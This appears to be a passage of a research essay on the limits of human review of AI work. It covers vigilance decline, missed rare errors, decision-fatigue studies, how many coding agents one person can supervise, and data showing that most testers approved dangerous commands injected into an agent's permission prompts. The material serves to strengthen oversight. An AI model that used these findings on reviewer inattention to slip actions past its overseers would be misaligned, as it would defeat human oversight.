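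Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a session when the signal stays in view. This is encouraging for reviewers, but the laboratory signals he had in mind were much simpler than a fault in a program. Reviewers also don't judge a new item every 2.5 seconds, so on Parasuraman's analysis they should keep their sensitivity and mainly become less willing to object. See and colleagues' results make that less certain. An engineer who watches an AI agent's actions scroll past, ready to stop it, is in a situation much closer to that of Mackworth's participants.

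The vigilance experiments give more reason to worry about reviewers who monitor work as it happens than about other reviewers. They don't support a rule that review becomes worthless after half an hour.

### When errors become rare

The low-prevalence effect is a bigger concern for ordinary review because it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. They missed 30% when 1% of the pictures did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

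Suppose those miss rates applied to a reviewer who checks 1,000 items of AI output, first from a poor system and then from a good one.

| | Poor system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 500 | 10 |
| Share of faults missed | 7% | 30% |
| Faults missed | 35 | 3 |
| Faults caught | 465 | 7 |
| Items read per fault caught | 2 | 143 |

The good system is clearly better, since it lets 3 faults through instead of 35. It makes 50 times fewer faults, but the number that get through falls less than twelvefold. If the reviewer had still missed only 7%, fewer than one fault would have got through on average. If the firm uses the better system to produce twelve times as much work, and hires enough reviewers to read it all, 36 faults get through, about as many as before.

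The higher miss rate matters most when a single fault can do serious harm. If one fault could expose every customer's medical records, the firm pays for review mainly to catch such a fault, and a reviewer who misses 30% of faults is a poor final check.

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

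The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. That seems right, but the radiologists may have felt freer to flag doubtful cases in the laboratory, where a false alarm doesn't send a woman for more tests. They did flag more of the healthy cases there (27% against 20% in the clinic), though the difference could be due to chance.

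*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare. The effect looked more extreme in a baggage-screening game with millions of trials, which Mitroff and Biggs analysed in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to see.

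Mitroff thinks players responded to how often each kind of item appeared, rather than to how often banned items appeared overall. If code reviewers do the same, seeing small faults often won't keep them alert to serious ones. They might catch nearly every badly named variable and still miss a security hole that appears once a month.

All of these people were searching pictures rather than checking AI-written code or prose, where the error may be something missing. A reviewer of AI output could do better or worse than 30%, though the direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over than its size.

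### Reluctance or giving up early

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one. Their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before saying a target was present, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

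The leading theory has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long they search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that people give up earlier when targets are rare, answering "absent" sooner and looking at fewer objects.

The large criterion shift in the meta-analysis doesn't rule this out. Caruso and colleagues calculated the criterion from people's final answers, and someone who never looks at the bottom corner of a picture will neither find a target there nor mistake something else for one. Hits and false alarms both fall, just as they do when a person becomes more reluctant to report a target.

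Eye tracking can distinguish targets people never look at from targets they look at but fail to report. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search for two kinds of target, each present in 10% of displays. Under ordinary conditions, the students missed 32% of targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that contained one, which leaves about 14% in which they looked at it but didn't report it. A reviewer who reads every line could likewise miss errors they have looked at.

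Hurrying alone doesn't explain the effect. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. People became more willing to report a target and raised more false alarms, but they did not answer "present" any faster. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in the title of their 60-person experiment, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, long sessions and rare errors both impair review partly through mind wandering.

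Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Most reviewers don't get feedback after each item, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their criterion shifts.

When targets are rare and they get no feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target. Code reviewers who rarely see a real fault might similarly start objecting to trivial things, which would look diligent in the records but wouldn't help them find the real faults.

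### Breaks, bursts and seeded errors

There is good evidence that breaks help in monitoring tasks. In addition to Mackworth's result with a half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. It is less clear how long a person should work between breaks. As of 2015, US airport screeners spent no more than 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine, but nobody seemed to know where the limit had come from. Breaks also don't solve the problem of rare errors, because a well-rested reviewer still encounters a fault in only one item out of 100.

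Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven approaches and raised detection with only one, inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

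The airport study, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, used a similar burst. Screeners examined five sets of X-rays, with many weapons in the fourth set and few in the others. They were better at detecting weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again. A software team could copy this by starting a review session with a dozen changes, half of them known to be faulty, and telling reviewers which ones were faulty.

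Becker and colleagues tried mixing known targets into the work instead. Detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in the eye-tracking experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another experiment with 81 students. Feedback on the added targets improved overall accuracy, but adding them raised detection even without feedback. The students probably searched better because targets seemed more common.

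The students worked through 50 seeded displays for every 150 real ones, so they did a third more work to cut misses by about a quarter at best. If a second person had instead spent that extra time re-examining a third of the real displays, and had found 68% of the targets the first person missed there, misses would have fallen from 32% to just under 25%, about the same as with seeding. This assumes the two people don't find the same targets hard. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, seeding did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

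Seeding also seems to help only with the kinds of error that people seed. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os but seeded only one of them, detection of the other didn't improve. Eye tracking suggests this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the seeded target they had seen most often. A team that seeds its AI-written code with arithmetic slips might get better at finding those but not security holes. Becker and colleagues used very simple shapes, and they leave open whether seeding a variety of weapons, for example, would make screeners better at finding weapons in general.

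Targets were also more common in these experiments than errors would be for a reviewer of good AI output. Real targets appeared in 20% of displays, and seeded ones raised that to 40%. If 1% of real items were faulty, a manager would have to add 650 faulty items to every 1,000 real ones to reach 40%. Reaching 10% would take 100, which is more realistic, but somebody would have to write them and make sure that none ends up in the finished product.

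Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one. In the United States, they must retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't.

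Seeding work with known faults lets a manager estimate the miss rate, even where it doesn't improve detection. If reviewers miss 30 of 100 seeded faults, their true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 21 and 39%. But if the seeded faults are easier to spot than the ones the AI system makes, the estimate will be too low.

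## Do reviewers decide worse after many decisions?

Long sessions and rare errors affect what a reviewer notices. If decision fatigue is also real and large, an engineer who has approved thirty changes in a morning will judge the next one less well, even if the first thirty were easy.

### The parole judges

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for parole, that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat, which split the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break.

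Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated rulings wear judges down, making them more likely to take the easier option of refusing a prisoner's request and leaving his situation unchanged. Refusing does seem to have been easier, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for approvals, and the written verdicts were about half as long. When the researchers put the number of earlier cases and the minutes elapsed into the same analysis, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. That fits decision fatigue better than ordinary tiredness, but the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that their effects are hard to separate.

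The fall to almost zero makes the effect look bigger than it usually was, because few sessions were long enough to reach the last positions on the graph. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues report a fall of about 45 percentage points if you count only 80% of each session's cases. They also counted postponements as refusals, and these made up nearly half the total. A judge who postpones a case leaves the prisoner in prison for now, but she may be waiting for a document rather than avoiding a hard choice.

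A fall of 45 points would still be enormous. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, replied that the conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to the timing of the breaks. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three lawyers and a judge. They argued that prisoners who had a lawyer were more likely to appear soon after a break. If lawyers help prisoners win, this ordering alone would produce some of the pattern.

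*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two of its four authors with the original study, tested this objection on 804 newly collected parole decisions from the same setting. The approval rate fell less than in the original study, from about 60% to about 30%. As the critics had said, prisoners who appeared later had lawyers less often. The first three in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have one than the rest, and having one went with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two gives about 3 points, so lawyers seem to explain little of the fall in the newer data, though they may have mattered more in the original sample.

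It is still unclear how random the order of cases was, because the two published accounts are hard to reconcile. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. In 2025 Meier and colleagues wrote that only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer and that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes disrupted it. They also found that 11 of the 12 characteristics they checked did not vary systematically with a prisoner's place in the order. This is some evidence that the order was close to random, but characteristics missing from the files can't be checked.

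The psychologist Andreas Glöckner proposed in 2016 that judges might produce the pattern by planning their time sensibly. Suppose a judge wants to eat at one o'clock. At ten to one, she hears the next case if she expects it to be short and otherwise leaves it until after lunch. Because requests take longer to grant than to refuse, her sessions will tend to end with refusals and begin with approvals, even if she doesn't tire during the day. Glöckner simulated judges who planned this way and showed that their rulings could follow a similar pattern.

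Meier and colleagues answer that the judges received each file only when the case began. They also found that cases late in a session were about as long as early ones, and that the fall shrank but did not disappear when they left out the first three or last three cases. These are good answers, at least for the newer data. But Glöckner's account also predicts that the number of cases heard should matter more than the minutes elapsed, so the finding in the original study that looked most like decision fatigue fits his explanation too.

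Some decline probably happened, since it appeared in two sets of rulings, but its cause is much less certain. The judges' breaks gave them food, rest and perhaps a better mood, and Danziger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered. They also didn't measure mental fatigue directly.

### Ego depletion

The parole study drew on ego depletion, a theory that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, self-control and making choices use the same limited mental resource, so a person who has made many choices has less left for the next task until rest, food or a better mood restores it. In one experiment that Danziger and colleagues cite, people tolerated less pain after making a series of choices between consumer goods. In another study, German car buyers became more likely to accept the manufacturer's standard option as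 they worked through a list of features, especially after choices with many alternatives.

Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the basic effect. Groups of laboratories ran large replications in 2016 and 2021, with methods fixed in advance. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, write that several preregistered tests failed to find the basic effect, and that current accounts emphasize motivation and attention more than a resource that runs out.

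These failures are evidence against the idea that making decisions uses up a limited supply of mental fuel. People might still decide worse later in the day, because thinking hard becomes unpleasant after a while and other things start to look more attractive. If that is the reason, a reviewer late in the day would drift towards easy answers, but she could still do careful work if she had a good enough reason. A manager might then get better reviews by telling her which changes could do serious damage, which shouldn't help much if she has run out of mental fuel.

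### Doctors and analysts

Much of the field evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can follow thousands of similar decisions through a working day. Linder and colleagues found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription takes less effort than explaining to a patient with a cold why antibiotics won't help.

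Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, tested this idea with records of 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian GPs. They predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients often ask for (antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines) and fewer of the preventive drugs that a doctor has to think of and argue for (statins and osteoporosis medicines). For every 15 additional patients, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by about a fifth for statins and a quarter for osteoporosis medicines. Opioid prescribing didn't change significantly, and benzodiazepine prescribing fell, contrary to the prediction. All of these results except the fall in benzodiazepine prescribing were replicated in a second sample from 2000 to 2003.

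The antibiotic effect is small. An 8.7% rise in the odds would take the average prescribing rate from 12.1% to about 13.0%. The effect on preventive drugs is larger, but it may mostly reflect which patients come at which time of day. Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex, Indigenous status and benefit card, and for whether the patient was new to the practice. They also adjusted for the doctor's age, sex and location, and for the weekday, season and year. They did not adjust for the diagnosis. Someone who wakes up with a fever might get an appointment late that day, while someone with a heart condition might have booked a morning check-up weeks ago. Antibiotic prescriptions would then rise during the day and statin prescriptions would fall, even if the doctor didn't get tired.

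Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, came closer to comparing patients with the same diagnosis. From about two million consultations in the Israeli army, they selected 95,809 in which the doctor had recorded an upper respiratory infection. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of these patients at 8 a.m., 9.6% at noon, 8.3% at 1 p.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m. Soldiers are not typical patients, so this doesn't refute the Australian result, but it gives more reason to consider whether differences between morning and afternoon patients might help explain that result.

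The same army doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., and Gutman and colleagues attribute the fall to decision fatigue. Their tests did not adjust for differences between patients, and soldiers who wake up ill presumably see the doctor early. Exemptions from particular duties are better evidence. They fell from 7.8% at 8 a.m. to 5.9% at noon, recovered to 7.0% at 1 p.m., and fell again to 5.6% at 4 p.m. The recovery around lunchtime resembles the parole result, though patients may also have differed by time of day.

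Researchers have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer statin prescriptions, more emergency referrals and less sick leave as signs of decision fatigue. Each case has a plausible explanation of why the choice that became more common was easier. But if antibiotic prescriptions had fallen during the day, someone could have attributed that to tired doctors avoiding paperwork. Because decision fatigue could explain a change in either direction, a change in one direction is weak evidence for it unless the researchers predicted that direction beforehand.

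Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts became less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, after issuing many forecasts in a day. Because forecasts can be checked against actual earnings, the study could measure accuracy, which is closer to what a manager of reviewers wants to know than a prescribing rate is. But the decline in accuracy is hard to interpret because the analysts tended to deal with important firms first, and may have chosen to spend less effort on the rest. Showing that the number of earlier forecasts caused the decline would require comparing forecasts for equally important and equally predictable firms.

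### Swedish nurses on the telephone

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a study to avoid these problems. It was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they had access to the data. They therefore could not find a pattern in the results and then decide that decision fatigue predicts it.

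The data came from 1177, a Swedish telephone service on which specialist nurses judge how urgently callers need to see someone in person. Nurses rate each call on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". On a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse takes 21 calls, with about five minutes between them. The system assigns new calls to nurses more or less at random, so nurses can't leave difficult calls for later in the shift.

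Andersson and colleagues first explored 203,100 older judgements to find fair comparisons, then applied the same rules to new data on 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They settled on two comparisons:

- Between one and five in the afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken 25.6 calls. The afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken 4.2. Both groups were drawing callers from the same pool at the same time of day.
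- Some nurses took at least five calls in quick succession, had a break of 8 to 40 minutes, and then took at least five more. Andersson and colleagues compared the calls before the break with those after it.

They tested two predictions. The first was that tired nurses would drift towards their personal defaults, meaning the rating a nurse most often gives to a particular type of call, such as chest pain. This prediction comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. If fatigue increases that effort, a nurse will ask fewer questions and rely more on what she already expects. The second prediction was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and saves further questioning.

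For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect in the predicted direction)

In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
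|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Choosing the personal default | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Overlapping shifts | Urgency rating | 0.05 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before and after a break | Choosing the personal default | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before and after a break | Urgency rating | 0.04 standard deviations lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) | 48 |

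The Bayes factors look more decisive than they are. To calculate one, you have to say how big the effect might be if it exists. Andersson and colleagues used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so most of the effects they allowed for were bigger than the five-point urgency scale could show. This counts heavily against the fatigue hypothesis. For urgency ratings on overlapping shifts, the estimate was 0.07 of a point with a standard error of 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which assumes that any effect is small, the odds change from 22 to 1 against fatigue to roughly 2 to 1 in favour of a very slight effect.

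The intervals are a better guide because they depend much less on that choice. At the upper end of the interval for urgency ratings, a morning's work raised them by about 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale. At the upper end for default choices, a nurse who otherwise chose her default half the time would choose it 55% of the time. The study is therefore compatible with a slight effect of fatigue, but not with anything like the fall in the parole data, at least for these nurses. Each main test used fewer than 10,000 calls because most calls didn't fit either comparison, but that was enough to rule out large effects.

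In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. People who ring at midnight probably have more urgent problems, and other clinics are closed then. When Andersson and colleagues compared fresh and tired nurses at the same hour, they found almost no difference. If they had looked only at the time of day, they could have concluded that nurses become more cautious as they tire. Studies of prescribing by time of day could make the same mistake.

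Andersson and colleagues note that they tested only one version of decision fatigue in one organisation, and that the software guiding the nurses through each caller's symptoms may have protected them from the effects of tiredness. The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. They also had to infer shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. For review, it also matters that the study compared the nurses' ratings with their own habits and with each other, but not with what the callers turned out to need.

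### Tired, unwilling or wrong

People often use "decision fatigue" for three things: feeling tired, being less willing to make an effort, and making worse decisions. According to the theory, each leads to the next, but this doesn't always happen. A nurse at the end of a shift may feel exhausted and still ask every question, because she knows that a caller with chest pain could die. An engineer may put less effort into reviewing the last ten changes of the day and make no more mistakes than usual, because all ten only correct spelling in the help pages.

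Each of the three needs its own measurement. You can ask reviewers whether they feel tired. You can measure effort by how long they spend on a change, how many related files they open and whether they run the program. The Swedish study has some evidence on effort, which shows hardly any change. Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it, but slightly shorter for morning nurses than for afternoon ones. To find out whether reviewers decide worse, you have to measure their miss and false-alarm rates.

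Most of the studies that seem to support decision fatigue show only that decisions changed. A judge who grants fewer requests has become stricter, but she may be just as good at telling which prisoners will reoffend. Meier and colleagues did look at what happened afterwards, and found that a prisoner was about 0.9 percentage points more likely to return to prison for each place later in the order. They conclude that early release reduces reoffending. If they are right, the extra refusals late in a session did harm, but that would also be true if judges were already too strict and became stricter, without getting worse at telling which prisoners would reoffend.

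The easy choice for a parole judge is to refuse, while for a code reviewer it is usually to approve. If fatigue does push people towards the easy choice, a company could make rejection easier than approval, for instance by dropping any AI-written change unless the reviewer writes a sentence explaining why it is safe. Tired reviewers might then reject more good work, which wastes money but is less dangerous than letting faults through. They might also learn to write a meaningless sentence to get changes approved.

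### Does the argument about capacity need decision fatigue?

The argument that human review is limited does not depend on decision fatigue. The limit on how much a person can check in an hour applies from the first change of the day to the last. Nobody has suggested that Paulk's students missed defects because they had made too many decisions.

Even a large effect from decision fatigue would be small next to a tenfold gap. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faults at the start of a session and 30% by the end, a fall as steep as the one in the newer parole data. If the decline is steady, she catches 45% on average. Eliminating decision fatigue would raise that to 60%, so she would catch a third more faults in the same time. That would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't let her check ten times as much.

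Decision fatigue matters more for the number of hours a person can review in a day. The earlier example of a ten-person team assumed two hours each per day. If the quality of their decisions holds up, they could perhaps review for six, which would triple the team's capacity. The Swedish result is mildly encouraging, since the morning nurses were still making much the same judgements after six and a half hours. But they were talking to a new person every few minutes and had software to guide them. Someone who spends the day reviewing intricate code faces a heavier cognitive load, and her decisions could get worse for that reason even if the number of decisions had no effect.

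These studies are weak evidence about people who make hundreds of decisions a day. The parole judges averaged 23 cases, the Swedish nurses 21 calls, and the Australian doctors about 15 recorded consultations. Someone who has to approve each step an AI system proposes could pass those totals in a morning. If she starts approving everything without comment, she may be tired, or she may have decided, perhaps correctly, that most requests aren't worth her time.

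A company could test this by copying the Swedish design. It would stagger its reviewers' working hours, assign changes to them at random and plant known faults. It could then compare reviewers near the end of their shift with those who had just started, at the same time of day, by counting the faults each group missed and the sound changes each group rejected.

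## How many AI agents can one person supervise at once?

An engineer who uses AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program) can run several at once and turn to whichever needs her attention. This makes better use of her time than watching one agent work, but it has drawbacks that a single task wouldn't have.

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, as Cummings and Mitchell explain in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of people supervising several drones. If two agents need help at once, one has to wait. Each time the supervisor switches, she also has to remind herself what she asked this agent to do, what it has tried and why. She can't hold all that in working memory for several agents, so she has to reread it or keep notes.

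*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 developers at Microsoft who had run coding agents in parallel. Fourteen found switching between agents mentally taxing, 11 had missed changes in an agent's status, and 15 had trouble reconstructing the decisions an agent had made. These answers don't show how many minutes a developer loses with each switch. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure that time for drone operators but couldn't, because their software recorded when an operator turned to a drone but not when she understood its situation.

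### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers were already trying to calculate how many machines one person can run in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working properly again:

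fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of an engineer's attention. It takes up 3 of every 30 minutes, so she can run ten agents. If she also checks its work, and each agent then needs 15 minutes of her attention in total, the number she can run (the fan-out) falls to 27/15 + 1, or 2.8, so she can't quite keep three going.

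Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that she never pauses and that the agents need her attention one after another, with no overlap. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If she stayed within that limit, she could supervise seven agents instead of ten.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They expect the first two steps to take longer as robots are added, and they think the effort of recovering context probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If our engineer needs five minutes per agent instead of three, her fan-out falls from 10 to 6.4.

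A high fan-out isn't always worth having. Olsen and Goodrich point out that you can increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down. If an AI agent took 57 minutes over the same task, the fan-out would rise from 10 to 20, but no more work would get done per hour.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because observers can't see when someone is thinking about a robot. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* infers it from the number of robots a person actually keeps going. By the same reasoning, if an engineer can keep at most four agents busy and each runs alone for 27 minutes, each agent takes about nine minutes of her attention, even if she spends only one minute typing.

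### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If each agent in the first example waits three minutes on average, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5.

To measure waiting in practice, the researchers had 12 people, most with military or pilot training, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person completed an easier and a harder half-hour session. On average, drones waited 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of total waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Total waiting time also includes the time operators spent working out what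 to do.

Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing.

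Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, which would include problems the operator had seen and was thinking about. But the result suggests that an operator can have time to spare and still be supervising too many machines.

Earlier simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. These ranges are too wide to give a single human limit that would apply to AI agents.

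Waiting may also matter less for AI agents than for drones. A drone waiting for its operator may fly into enemy fire, whereas a coding agent that stops to ask a question usually just loses time. It doesn't take up the engineer's attention while it waits, so she could run more agents if she accepted less work from each. Delay is riskier when an agent has misunderstood its task and keeps working.

Questions from several agents also compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each answer delays the other waiting tasks. In this model, adding a task can change which of two others the person should handle first. The paper recommends coordinating the agents' questions centrally and weighing each one against the attention it takes. The model assumes that a person answers at most one question per period and that their availability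 in one period doesn't affect the next, so it leaves out the effort of recovering context.

### How many agents people run

Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers, recruited because they regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four agents, and eight usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, though one person described handing 20 small, separate jobs to agents in the cloud. These are enthusiasts at one company, so typical users probably run fewer.

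The team then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and helped developers divide up the work. The 16 developers in the survey each did two sets of six small programming jobs, one with the dashboard and one without, with up to 20 minutes for each set. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and the average number of jobs completed from 4.2 to 5.7. Developers also finished sooner, so they completed 63% more jobs per minute. The dashboard did not significantly improve their sense of control or their sense that they had successfully redirected the agents when they stepped in. Nobody had to review code in either condition, so the trial measured how well people keep agents busy and left out most of a reviewer's work.

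How long people leave an agent alone depends partly on how much they trust it, as Olsen and Goodrich found with robots. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work explained 2%. Two engineers using the same kind of agent for similar tasks might therefore be able to supervise quite different numbers at once.

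Organisations also limit neglect time by design. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of 86 deployed agent systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Reported strain

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both a reduced workload and this level of demand, which is possible because a job can take fewer hours and be more tiring per hour. The most demanding activities were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. The researchers recruited developers through social media and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample.

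The consulting firm BCG sponsored a larger survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). ITPro reports rates of 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing.

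The definition names AI as the cause of the fatigue, so people who say yes are also giving their own explanation of why they are tired. Some may have too much work, which could also be why they use so many tools. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* reports that productivity started to fall among people who used three or more AI tools at once. This doesn't establish a limit on how many agents a person can supervise, since someone can run ten agents in one tool or use three tools without supervising any agents.

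### Permission prompts

Many coding agents stop and ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, someone who judges every one correctly will approve 97%. A better measure is the hit rate, the share of dangerous commands that people reject, which Anthropic tried to measure. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about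 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Decision fatigue would explain a drift towards approval, but so would the low-prevalence effect, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another. Careless testers may also have clicked faster and so been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity. The testers also had no files of their own at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, 86% is a very high miss rate for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

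Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since nobody needs to study every request to open a web page, but 21% of developers often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files this way.

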